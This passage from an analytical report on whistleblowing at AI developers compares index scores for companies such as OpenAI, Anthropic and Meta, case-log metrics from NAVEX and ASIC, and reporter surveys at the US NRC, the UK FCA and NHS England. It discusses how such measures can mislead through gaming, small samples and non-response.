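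OpenAI's scores on two other criteria, acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, rose from 0 to 10 after its revised policy set deadlines. But those deadlines apply to reports of misconduct and not to safety concerns, and a single score for each deadline doesn't distinguish between the two.

Anthropic's score for an accessible policy rose from 0 to 10 after it published its rules on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the same time, its score fell from 10 to 0 for protecting people who go public and from 7 to 0 for having a separate route for complaints about executives. In 2025, the institute had relied mainly on Anthropic's questionnaire answers, and the published text probably gave the institute more to criticize. This creates a small incentive to keep a policy private, although Anthropic's overall score still rose.

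Meta's overall score more than doubled, from 2.2 to 4.7, and its score for AI provisions rose from 0 to 8. Meta was not among the five companies whose questionnaire answers the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, but it did answer in 2026. Some of its policies may have improved in between, but a company can gain a lot just by answering the questionnaire.

### Silence, self-description and conduct

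Treating missing information as a missing feature can produce wrong scores. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta scores of 10 each for letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. In 2026, it gave all three 0. The three companies are unlikely to have all dropped the feature within months, and OpenAI says in its announcement of the current policy that the Integrity Line allows such exchanges. The institute cites only the policy as its source for OpenAI's 2026 scores, so it may have overlooked the announcement.

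The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In practice, it seems to have believed some answers more than others. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI claimed full protection for people who take a concern outside the company, in reply to a question that included journalists among the possible recipients. Its attached note refers only to government agencies, and its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI scored 10 for protecting public disclosure in 2025 and 5 in 2026 for the same answer.

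By contrast, Google claimed the strictest deadlines of any company that responded to the Future of Life Institute in 2025: acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to escalate if the company missed them. It received 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. There may have been good reasons for these scores, such as a lack of public text supporting the claim, but the table gives only numbers.

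Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was still developing its protocol for reporting breaches of its safety framework. It also ticked the box for having a policy that already covers such breaches, and it scored 10 for protecting the people who report them.

Meta is also the clearest case of a company that has a good written policy but suppresses dissent. In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute calls Meta's policy scores "reasonable but undermined" by its active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent. Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta argues that she signed the agreement voluntarily.

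The scoring partly captured this weakness. Meta got 0 in both editions on the criterion that non-disparagement agreements must not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. But this is one of seven criteria in one of five groups, so a zero lowers the overall score by less than 0.3 points. Someone deciding whether to report a concern might reasonably consider this criterion decisive, which an average cannot reflect.

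Companies with no public record are hard to assess. DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai both scored 0.0 for policy quality, and the institute found no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at either. Some panel members said there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that no incidents had come to light. However, there would also be no known incidents at a company where staff were too afraid to speak.

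### AIWI's levels of transparency

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rates only what companies publish, so that it doesn't confuse an unpublished system with a bad one. *AI Companies*, the open call behind its publication campaign, defines three levels. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy, makes a general promise against retaliation and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who has enforceable rights under it, how investigations and appeals work, what the deadlines are, and when someone may go to the authorities or the public.

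At Level 2, a company would publish results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, what share of reporters later left the company, and how satisfied reporters were with the process and the outcome. It would also publish evidence that staff know and trust the system, and explain what it had improved. A company could reach Level 2 even if the figures it published were terrible.

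AIWI's original table covers six developers. All six met Level 0, only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level 2. Anthropic has since published a policy and is a borderline case. It told the Future of Life Institute that it also has an internal policy, which is not public, covering breaches of law and of company rules in general.

The campaign began in July 2025 and, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) count, gained more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. For Level 1, the campaign argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy would not hurt a company's competitive position, because the policy contains procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets. For Level 2, AIWI argues that any company that takes reporting seriously already collects these figures. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics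 on their whistleblowing cases. A developer with only three cases a year would have to leave out some detail to protect the people involved, but could still publish the total and how long each answer took.

AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 table, Google scored highest of the eight developers. Both results can be right if AI developers are generally behind other large companies, but the two evaluations may also have used different criteria. AIWI's own ratings are not a fully independent check on the Index, because AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality.

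### Scoring safety frameworks

SaferAI scores the frameworks that AI companies publish for managing catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The treatment of people who speak up is a small part of the assessment, in its section on risk culture.

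The study measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company with one clear sentence on speaking up can therefore score much better on this kind of scale than in the Index. For example, xAI has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. A scorer would count that as a commitment to protect people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute asks 29 questions of the same company, and that statement covers hardly any of them. In 2026, xAI got 3 out of 10 for information on external reporting, but 0 for deadlines, appeals and protection against specific forms of retaliation. Its overall score was 1.0 because it has disclosed little else.

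Stelling and colleagues also make their judgement easier to check than the Index does. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they publish the score with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. If the Index published the same information, readers could see why Google's stated deadlines earned so little.

They also calculate what a company would score if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion, which comes to 54%, three times the median. The same calculation on the Index's 2026 whistleblowing scores gives 7.8 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for the highest published score. A developer could therefore improve considerably by copying its competitors. It would still get only 2 for governance, because no company in the table has practices to copy for measurement, record-keeping or independent audits.

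### The case for scoring

Despite these faults, scoring is quick. The Future of Life Institute sent out its latest questionnaire on 20 April 2026, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and covered nine companies without needing access to case files. It applies the same criteria to every company and repeats the exercise about every six months. An employee choosing between two job offers, or a legislator wondering whether a deadline is realistic, can learn something from the table that no single company's policy would show.

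Scores also show specific gaps that a company can close quickly. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that it had no specific timelines, and a few months later its policy included some. The Index's table showed the gap before OpenAI closed it, but the Index may not have influenced the change, since California passed SB 53 during the same period.

No one knows whether companies with higher scores treat reporters better. Testing that would require outcome figures from several developers, and none publishes any. The institute could start by adding a few questions to its form: how many concerns the company logged last year, how many days the typical reporter waited for a finding, what share of reporters learned the outcome, and how many had left within two years. A company that declined to answer would still get a 0, but readers would know it had been asked.

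## Case records: how many reports come in and what becomes of them

A company would start with its case log to answer questions like these. The entry for the hypothetical engineer's report would give the date she made it, the channel she used, the category someone assigned it, the finding, the date the case closed and what the company did as a result. None of the developers that AIWI first rated had published figures from such a log, so the numbers below come from other industries.

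### How the measures work and how companies can game them

| Measure | Calculation | How to distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports from all channels in a year ÷ employees × 100 | Discourage reports, or log trivial questions, depending on which direction looks good |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | Remove the anonymous option |
| Substantiation rate | Cases with a finding that the concern was at least partly justified ÷ closed cases | Put inconvenient cases in a category that the rate leaves out |
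| Days to acknowledge | Median days from receipt to first reply | Send automatic replies |
| Days to close | Median days from receipt to closure | Close cases early, or when another department takes over |
| Share of reporters given an answer | Reporters who learned the outcome ÷ reporters whose cases closed | Count a form letter as an answer |
| Share of cases leading to a change | Cases after which the company changed a decision, system or rule ÷ closed cases | Count a reminder email as a change |
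| Retaliation claims | Reporters who complained of retaliation ÷ all reporters | File the complaints as ordinary workplace disputes |

Quick closure is probably the easiest of these to do, and it needs no bad intent. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines and case-management software, reports in its annual *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* that its clients closed between 15% and 25% of cases within 24 hours, depending on the type of concern. NAVEX warns that many of these cases are still under investigation. They were marked closed when someone referred them to another department, so the people who oversee the log stop tracking them. If compliance passed the engineer's concern to the testing team and closed the case that afternoon, the log would show a one-day case whether or not anyone ran the test.

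Rushing may also undermine real investigations. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025), which regulates companies, surveyed 134 of them about the year to June 2025. Companies that took less than three weeks on average to investigate found 15% of concerns justified, compared with 26% to 33% at slower companies. But only four companies were that fast, and they may have received more concerns that were easy to dismiss.

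The substantiation rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for insufficient information. If a developer confirms ten concerns, rejects ten and cannot decide ten more, its rate is 50% by NAVEX's method but 33% if all 30 closed cases count. At an AI developer, where many concerns are matters of technical judgement, the undecided group could be large.

Reclassifying a concern can remove it from the substantiation rate. The Australian companies judged that only 39% of the disclosures they received qualified for legal protection, and their average substantiation rate of 24% covers only those. Some sorting is legitimate, since a whistleblower channel also attracts personal grievances, but a company could improve its figures by moving awkward concerns into the category that isn't counted. At OpenAI, where only reports of misconduct lead to a formal finding,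 an evaluator should look at every case that moved into or out of that category.

Few organisations seem to track whether reporters get an answer. NAVEX's benchmarks do not include this measure, and neither do the six indicators that the Australian companies most often told ASIC they used. The nearest figure is the share of anonymous reporters who return to the system at least once after making a report. At NAVEX's typical client, it was 31% in 2025, a five-year high. The other 69% could not have read an investigator's question or learned the outcome through the system.

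A developer's log should also record whether anyone corrected the problem, separately from what happened to the person responsible. When reports were substantiated, NAVEX's clients most often disciplined someone. They reviewed or changed a policy only about 7% of the time, and took no action in 13.7% of cases. A developer could discipline whoever copied the test score and still release the model untested.

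Retaliation claims made up 1.2% of all reports to NAVEX's clients in 2025, and investigators substantiated 16% of them, far below the rate for reports in general. Perhaps many reporters mistake ordinary management decisions for punishment. It is also hard to prove why a manager wrote a poor review, and investigators may be reluctant to conclude that a colleague took revenge. The log alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. NAVEX cautions that few retaliation reports do not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation, since someone the company has punished for one report has good reason not to make another.

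### The NAVEX benchmark

NAVEX's data cover 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Together, these organisations have about 77 million employees. NAVEX calculates each measure for each organisation and then takes the median, so the largest organisations don't dominate the result.

| Measure, NAVEX clients | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
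| Share anonymous | 54% | 55% |
| Substantiation rate | 46% | 44% |
| Days to close | 21 | 28 |

Reporting rates vary widely around these medians. In 2025 the middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, so one company could receive about six times as many reports per employee as another and both would still be in that middle half.

One number is not enough to judge closing times. The median rose by a third, which NAVEX links to heavier caseloads and perhaps to new steps such as checking the output of AI tools. But when NAVEX uses each organisation's average instead of its median, the typical figure is 42 days in both years. The share of cases closed on the same day also fell sharply in every category, after a spike in 2024. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore be that fewer clients marked cases closed while work on them continued elsewhere,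 which would be an improvement.

NAVEX's clients are not a random sample of employers, since they have all chosen to buy a reporting system and their two largest industries are retail and health care. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that a busy hotline is a good sign. Its analysis leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which raises the figures, especially for small employers. A company with 500 staff enters the data only if it has at least two reports per 100 employees, which is above the overall median.

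ASIC's sample included companies with no reports, which such a cutoff would exclude. ASIC chose companies mostly at random within quotas for industry, size and type. Thirty of them, or 22%, had no reports, including two with at least 5,000 employees. The median was 0.22 disclosures per 100 employees. The companies supplied the numbers, and ASIC did not verify them.

The Australian median is not directly comparable with NAVEX's, because the Australian figure covers only disclosures made through designated whistleblower channels, and ASIC notes that definitions differ between countries and vendors. ASIC's comparison also needs correcting, because it gives 2.21 as the NAVEX median for 2024. In NAVEX's latest report, that figure is for clients who track every channel, and the median for all clients was 1.57. An AI developer comparing itself with "the NAVEX average" could easily make the same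 mistake.

### Why the same count can describe two different companies

The number of reports a company logs is the number of problems its staff noticed multiplied by the reporting rate, assuming that each reported problem produces one entry. Suppose staff at one developer notice 100 problems in a year and report 30% of them, while staff at another notice 40 and report 75%:

100 × 0.30 = 30

40 × 0.75 = 30

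Both companies log 30 reports, but 70 problems go unreported at the first and ten at the second. Trends are ambiguous too. If the first company logs 45 reports the following year, safety may be getting worse, with staff noticing 150 problems and still reporting 30% of them. Or trust may be improving, with staff noticing 100 problems again but reporting 45% of them.

The Australian data suggest that willingness to report accounts for much of the difference in disclosure rates between companies. Among companies with 5,000 or more employees, the median was 0.45 disclosures per 100 employees where staff had regular training about the channel, 0.19 where they had it only on joining, and 0.05 where they had none. Companies without training probably don't have only a ninth as many problems as those with regular training. The median in mining was about twelve times that in health care and social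 assistance. Companies that train staff may differ in other ways, but these gaps are large enough to make a low count poor evidence of safety.

An evaluator needs a second source to tell the two invented developers apart. The most direct is a survey that asks all staff what they noticed and whether they reported it. Another option is to check the log against problems found in some other way. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of release files at each company without looking at the log first. At the first company they find 20 problems that staff had noticed, of which six are in the log, a reporting rate of 30%. At the second they find eight, of which six are in the log, a rate of 75%. Dividing each company's 30 logged reports by its reporting rate gives the original totals of 100 and 40 noticed problems.

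This only works if the auditors are as likely to find unreported problems as reported ones. If auditors and staff both mainly catch obvious problems, the estimated rate will be too high. The auditors also have to ask whether anyone had noticed each problem, because staff can't report what they missed. Samples of 20 and eight would give only rough estimates.

The log itself contains some weaker clues about whether staff are afraid to report. NAVEX measures how long people wait between an incident and their report, because it reasons that fear of retaliation causes delay. The typical wait was eight days in 2025. An anonymous report is still better than none, but a growing delay or a shift from named to anonymous reports could be an early warning that staff are becoming afraid. In ASIC's survey, the companies with the smallest share of anonymous disclosures had a median of 0.75 disclosures per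 100 employees, compared with 0.49 for those with the largest share, but these groups contained only nine and twelve companies.

### Report volume and later lawsuits

The best-known test of what a high report count means is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. It measured how actively each firm used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often managers reviewed them. Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts, which suggests that a high count does not mostly reflect misconduct.

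In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers summarised an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms differ) in the use of the system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in total settlements the next year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

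The finding goes against a common assumption among executives. In an article for NAVEX, the researchers wrote that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. They pointed out that a company can reach that goal by keeping staff unaware of the system or uncomfortable using it.

They argued that internal reports warn managers early enough to fix a problem before it ends in court. That is plausible, but good management could also produce both the reports and the small number of lawsuits. The firms that used their systems most were older and more profitable, while firms with weak governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used them less. A board that takes problems seriously probably encourages reporting, hires better managers and settles disputes before anyone sues. If so, a badly run company that merely advertised its hotline would get more reports without the same benefit.

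Causation may also run the other way, because a company that expects lawsuits might tell people to take concerns straight to its lawyers and keep them out of the log, which would lower the count. But the real benefit of reporting could be larger than the figures suggest, because a firm with serious misconduct is likely to have both more reports and more lawsuits.

The data could not settle this because they came from the clients of a single vendor. *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020) identifies the vendor as NAVEX. The researchers never saw the text of the reports, so they could not check whether the reported problems were the ones that would otherwise have led to lawsuits. Accounts of a related result also differ. In 2018 the researchers found no link between internal reporting and reports to regulators, but Welch's 2020 article says firms with busier hotlines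 had fewer outside reports to the US workplace safety agency.

A company could test the causal claim by promoting its reporting channel in randomly chosen offices or teams first, then comparing their outcomes with those of the rest. At an AI developer, the number of releases that went ahead with a known, unresolved safety problem would be a better outcome to measure than lawsuits, because releasing a model after skipping a test may harm nobody who could sue.

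Welch also found that second-hand reports were 47.7% more likely than first-hand ones to be substantiated. He suggests that people reporting something that happened to others may check the facts first, while those directly affected sometimes keep quiet about valid complaints because they fear retaliation. An AI developer should therefore be slow to dismiss a report from an employee who only heard from a colleague that a test was missing.

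### Six safety reports in a year

A developer may receive too few safety reports for its yearly rates to mean much, even if it keeps an excellent log. At NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year. Most reports at a typical NAVEX client concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or discrimination. Product quality and safety, the category closest to concerns about an AI model, accounts for 0.69% of all reports. At that share, the developer would get one such report about every three years. The real number should be higher, since many of its staff work on safety, but it could easily be fewer than ten a year.

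Suppose the developer logs six safety reports in a year. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that average is 2.2 to 13.1 reports a year. The probability of six or more reports in a year would be 2.5% if the true average were 2.2, and the probability of six or fewer would also be 2.5% if it were 13.1. For a developer with 3,000 employees, the interval is 0.07 to 0.44 reports per 100 employees a year, and its upper end is about six times its lower end.

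A doubling from six reports to 12 the next year would also be weak evidence that the underlying rate had changed. If the rate had stayed the same, 18 reports over two years would still split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. Rates based on the six cases are even less certain. If investigators found three of the six justified, the substantiation rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%.

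Combining five years of records, with thirty reports in total, would narrow the interval for the yearly average to between 4.0 and 8.6. But an AI developer may have changed its models, managers and reporting policy during that time, so the average might not describe the company now. The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. If four engineers report the same skipped test, the log has four entries about one problem, and the interval is too narrow.

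With so few cases, reading the files is more informative than calculating rates. A board committee could go through all six in an afternoon and check whether each finding came before the release it concerned, whether the investigator understood the evidence, and what the company changed. SB 53 already requires large developers to give their directors much of this material every quarter.

### Concerns that stay in chats and meetings

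The log may also be short because staff raise most concerns elsewhere. An engineer might write in a team chat that a test result looks wrong, or object to a safeguard during a design review. OpenAI prefers staff to start with such discussions, and most people would not consider them reports. This is fine if the team fixes the problem. But if a manager replies that there is no time and the engineer lets it drop, the concern never becomes a case, so no deadline or follow-up applies.

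NAVEX's figures suggest that organisations miss many concerns when they record only web and hotline reports. In 2025, clients that recorded concerns from all sources, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for clients that recorded only web and hotline reports. Reports from the other sources had the highest substantiation rate, at 60%, compared with 39% for web reports and 33% for hotline calls. These reports nearly always identify the person who made them, so the investigator can ask for more details. Managers may also pass on only the concerns they already believe, which would raise the rate without making conversations a better source.

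A workable rule would be to log an objection when the team makes its decision and the person who objected still thinks there is a serious risk. The design-review form could include space for the objection and the reason for going ahead anyway. Logging every doubt raised in a chat would be less workable, because thousands of minor technical remarks would bury the serious ones, and engineers might speak less freely if each comment opened a case.

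An evaluator can estimate the share of unresolved safety objections missing from the log by taking a random sample of design reviews and release discussions and checking the log for each such objection raised in them. If the sample contained 40 objections and only two were in the log, the official count would be a very poor measure of how the company handles disagreement over safety. Staff would have to know in advance that someone might read these discussions, and some would then move their doubts to private messages or keep them to themselves.

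## Surveys of people who reported a concern

A case log records the company's view of how it handled a concern, while a reporter survey collects the account of the person who raised it. In the hypothetical engineer's case, the log might accurately show an acknowledgement after one day and a finding after six. She may remember that the investigator could not read the test log and that a manager stopped inviting her to planning meetings.

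No AI developer is publicly known to survey people who reported a concern, so the examples below come from a nuclear regulator, a financial regulator and a health service.

### Whom to ask, when, and who should do it

The survey should go to everyone who raised a concern in the period, including people who had their concern rejected, withdrew it, told only a manager, or have since left the company. If the investigators choose whom to invite, they will tend to pick the people they got on with.

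The company should survey reporters twice, first when the case closes and again six to twelve months later. At closure, they still remember how long the case took and what the investigator told them. The second survey is needed because retaliation usually takes longer to show. Waiting for closure to send the first survey would miss the slowest cases, so the company should also send it to anyone whose case is still open after, say, 90 days.

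Someone other than the people who handled the concerns should collect the answers, since few employees will tell an investigator that he handled their concern badly. An outside survey firm or university can take the contact list, gather the answers and give the company only totals. The survey is then confidential but not anonymous, because the outside body has to know who answered to send the second round. It also needs to know how each case ended, as explained below.

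### Eight questions

| Subject | Question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Could you explain your concern and your evidence before anyone decided? | Closure |
| Speed | Did you get an answer in time for it to affect the decision you were worried about? | Closure |
| Competence | Did the people who looked into it understand the technical issue? | Closure |
| Explanation | Did someone tell you what they had found, and why? | Closure |
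| Result | Do you think the company reached the right decision about your concern? | Closure |
| Hazard | As far as you know, is the problem you reported still there? | Both |
| Treatment afterwards | Which of these things have happened to you since you raised the concern? (list) | Both |
| Reporting again | If you noticed a similar problem tomorrow, would you raise it inside the company? | Both |

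Respondents should be able to answer "partly" or "don't know". "Don't know" is a useful answer to the hazard question because an engineer who cannot say whether anyone ran the missing test has not received a full response to the concern.

Each question covers one thing, whereas the published results of real surveys sometimes combine several. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a single count of the people who found a review panel "sufficiently knowledgeable, independent, impartial, timely, and thorough". One person disagreed, but a reader cannot tell whether that person thought the panel was biased or slow.

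The question about how people were treated after reporting a concern needs the most care. The NRC gave people a list of eleven consequences, from a "cold shoulder" to reassignment, and asked which they had experienced as a result of using its procedures. This requires people to judge why something happened as well as whether it did. It is better to ask first what happened, and then whether the person thinks the concern was the reason. The company can also ask the first question of colleagues who never reported anything and compare the answers, and it can check career records separately.

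### What missing answers do to a result

Suppose 20 people raised concerns, 12 answered the survey, and nine of those were satisfied. The company could truthfully announce that 75% of respondents were satisfied, but it wouldn't know whether the other eight people were. The share of all 20 who were satisfied could be anywhere from 45%, if none of those eight were, to 85%, if all of them were.

These limits hold regardless of why people did not answer. The gap between them always equals the share who didn't answer, here 40 percentage points, so surveying ten times as many people would not narrow the gap if the response rate stayed the same.

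The case log can support a better guess, because the company knows how the cases of the silent eight ended. Say it upheld ten of the 20 concerns and rejected ten. Eight people with upheld concerns answered, of whom seven were satisfied, and four with rejected concerns answered, of whom two were satisfied. If the people who didn't answer felt like those who did and whose cases ended the same way, satisfaction among all 20 would be about 69%:

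0.5 × 87.5% + 0.5 × 50% = 68.75%

The estimate is lower than 75% because people whose concerns were rejected answered less often. It is still a guess, since people who ignored the survey after a bad experience may differ from those who filled it in.

Reminders are the simplest remedy when people don't respond to a survey. When the US Office of Research Integrity surveyed people who had reported research misconduct, it prepared a script for telephone reminders. It also compared the people who completed the survey with the initial cases, which lets readers see who did not respond.

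### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two formal procedures for employees who disagree with it. An employee files a non-concurrence to object to a draft document, or a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency already holds (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*). An objection to releasing an AI model is often a similar technical dispute.

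NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency, and nine answered. All nine said management had heard their views, eight felt understood and fairly treated, and seven said the agency had fully considered their views. Six had received an award.

The NRC did not survey people who had left the agency. It had issued decisions on 24 differing professional opinions since 2004, so if each came from a different person, the survey missed half of those people. Eight people felt fairly treated, which is 89% of those who answered, but the share among all 24 could be anywhere from 33% to 96%.

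Less favorable results from what was probably the same survey appeared four years later in a study of reprisal and "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a perception that management discourages concerns or that raising them leads to reprisal. According to the study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), some of the people who had filed these opinions believed that they had been reassigned, excluded from work or given lower evaluations, but the agency redacted the number.

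Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, had requested the study. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published a leaked, unredacted copy of one page. Its percentages for the earlier survey fit one or two people out of nine. Both accounts can therefore be accurate, because most of the nine felt fairly treated and one or two believed that they had suffered for speaking up. The 2014 summary gave figures only for the favourable answers from these nine.

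Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives the results of a 2013 survey of people who had used the agency's non-concurrence procedure. Of those surveyed, 75% reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views.

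It is unclear how many people these percentages describe. The first four match six, five, two and two people out of eight. The 32% cannot come from a group of eight, so the NRC may have counted consequences only among those who reported at least one. In that case, the share of all respondents with a poor review would be well below 75%.

Performance ratings, unlike feelings of exclusion, can be checked against records. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general looked into earlier claims of lowered ratings and confirmed that several people had received a lower score in the rating period right after a non-concurrence. He could not establish that the non-concurrence was the reason.

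The NRC surveyed both groups again about cases closed between 2014 and 2016. Compared with the first survey, fewer of the non-concurrence respondents thought their evaluations had suffered. But response rates had fallen for both procedures, so the change may only reflect who answered. According to the study, a wider decline in responses to the agency's surveys could mean staff were dissatisfied with what management had done about earlier results.

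In the second survey, every percentage for people who had filed differing professional opinions was either 0 or 100, and 100% of them reported a negative consequence. A single respondent would produce this pattern. Lochbaum acknowledges that possibility but adds that more than one filer told him privately that they had reported harm in the survey.

The study gives little weight to these small numbers because its purpose was to collect feedback, which is reasonable. A single credible account of a punitive performance review is reason to look into the manager's conduct, whatever the response rate. But a claim that treatment is improving would need more respondents.

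These surveys still found perceived negative consequences that formal complaints mostly missed. The researchers asked the inspector general, the personnel, legal and civil rights offices and the staff union for reports of reprisal. They found about five in three years and could not rule out double counting. Yet the study reports that a "large number" of people who had used the procedures believed they had suffered some negative consequence.

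A 2018 assessment included a third survey of people involved in the two procedures. Harrison used the survey, interviews and written comments to compile more than 400 concerns about how the procedures worked. Records in the tracking systems confirmed the complaints that cases took too long, but could not confirm or refute the others, such as those about reviewers' independence or competence.

According to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the agency decided to act on seven of the reprisal study's nine proposals. One was to ask all employees whether they had experienced reprisal, but by spring 2019 the survey that would include the new questions had been delayed until fiscal year 2020. The agency had also not yet chosen a way to establish the facts when someone alleged retaliation.

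The procedures have since changed again. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, an NRC official says that the agency has been slow to resolve these disputes and that many are "not all that safety significant". Congress has told the agency to keep the disputes' effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. Faster answers would address one of the staff's main complaints. But employees may feel less heard than before if managers classify their concerns as minor, and the agency would need another survey to find out whether they do.

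### The Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, surveyed people who had reported wrongdoing to it. Most were current or former employees of firms, or had a personal connection to one. The results therefore concern how a regulator receives and answers reports, and cannot show how an employer treats its own staff after they report. However, 13 of 21 respondents said one reason they contacted the FCA was that they had complained internally and been ignored.

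FCA staff picked 68 people who had dealt with different members of its whistleblowing team and sent them 25 questions online in January 2022 (*Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022*, 2023). Twenty-one (31%) completed the survey, and three more answered some of it. The FCA received 1,041 reports in the year to March 2022, so even the 68 people invited were a small and selected group.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 15 of the 21 people who answered were dissatisfied overall, four were neutral and two were satisfied. That makes 71% of those who answered dissatisfied, but the share of all 68 could be anywhere from 22% to 91%, depending on the views of the 47 who did not answer. Angry people may have been more likely to respond, or the angriest may have given up on the FCA and not responded.

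The answers about separate steps are more useful than the total. Thirteen of 21 respondents said the FCA had explained confidentiality very or extremely well, but nine of the 19 who answered about how well it had explained the progress of a report chose "not well". The FCA concluded that respondents were satisfied with its initial communication, but these figures suggest they were satisfied with only some of it. Most of the 17 people who had asked for updates did not find them reassuring, and one complained that the updates "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not".

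Eight of the nine people who had received a final answer were dissatisfied with it. The other 12 were still waiting, so a survey sent only when a case closed would have missed them.

About half of the respondents would nevertheless report to the FCA again. *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that almost 40% were unlikely to do so or definitely would not. Only two respondents were satisfied, so willingness to report again clearly measures something other than satisfaction. Some may have felt a duty to report, and others may have had nowhere else to go. An AI developer should likewise be careful about reading "I would report again" as praise.

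The FCA attributed much of the dissatisfaction to how little it told people who reported concerns. The law restricts what it may disclose about firms, and the FCA had interpreted this to mean saying very little. After the survey it reconsidered and promised to tell people more when their case closed, including what steps it had taken, why it had or had not acted, and the outcome. It also promised a better web form and more training for the whistleblowing team, and said staff who assess reports would send follow-up questions earlier.

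These changes address the complaints about explanation, but they address those about inaction only if the FCA was in fact acting. The FCA says that roughly a third of the cases it closed from January 2022 led to action, which could be as little as a letter to the firm. The survey report did not match answers with case results, so readers cannot tell how many of the dissatisfied people had reported something the FCA pursued.

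### Freedom to Speak Up in the English health service

Hospitals and other providers in England's National Health Service have Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach when they do not want to go through a manager. Guardians ask the people they have helped whether, given their experience, they would speak up again. The National Guardian's Office compiled the answers for the year to March 2024, when it counted more than 32,000 cases. About four in five of the people who gave feedback said they would speak up again.

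Hundreds of organisations ask the same short question in the same way, which allows comparisons over time that neither the NRC nor the FCA surveys offer. But the guardian who asks the question also handled the case, which makes "no" an awkward answer. Guardians also usually pass concerns to managers to resolve, so a nurse may be grateful to the guardian but think the hospital did nothing.

The 80% also leaves out everyone who gave no feedback. If 40% of people had answered, for example, the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Most cases concern how colleagues behave or how staff are treated, and only about a fifth involve patient safety, so the figure is weak evidence of how people feel after reporting a danger to patients.

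The future of the national figures became uncertain in July 2025, when a government-commissioned review of patient safety bodies, led by Penny Dash, recommended closing the National Guardian's Office. The government accepted the review's recommendations. The local guardians were to stay, so hospitals could keep asking the question, but comparing hospitals would require another body to collect the answers under the same rules.

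### Why satisfaction is hard to read

People tend to be happier when they get the result they wanted. Suppose that every year a company satisfies 90% of the people whose concerns it upholds and 40% of the people whose concerns it rejects. If the share of concerns it upholds falls from 60% to 30%, overall satisfaction drops from 70% to 55%, even though the company has treated people no worse. A company could also raise overall satisfaction by upholding more minor complaints.

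Surveys should therefore report results separately for people whose concerns were upheld and people whose concerns were rejected. Answers from the second group are more informative, because any satisfaction they report can't be explained by a favourable result. OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns ends without a finding on whether the danger was real, so a survey there would have to separate concerns that changed a decision from those that did not.

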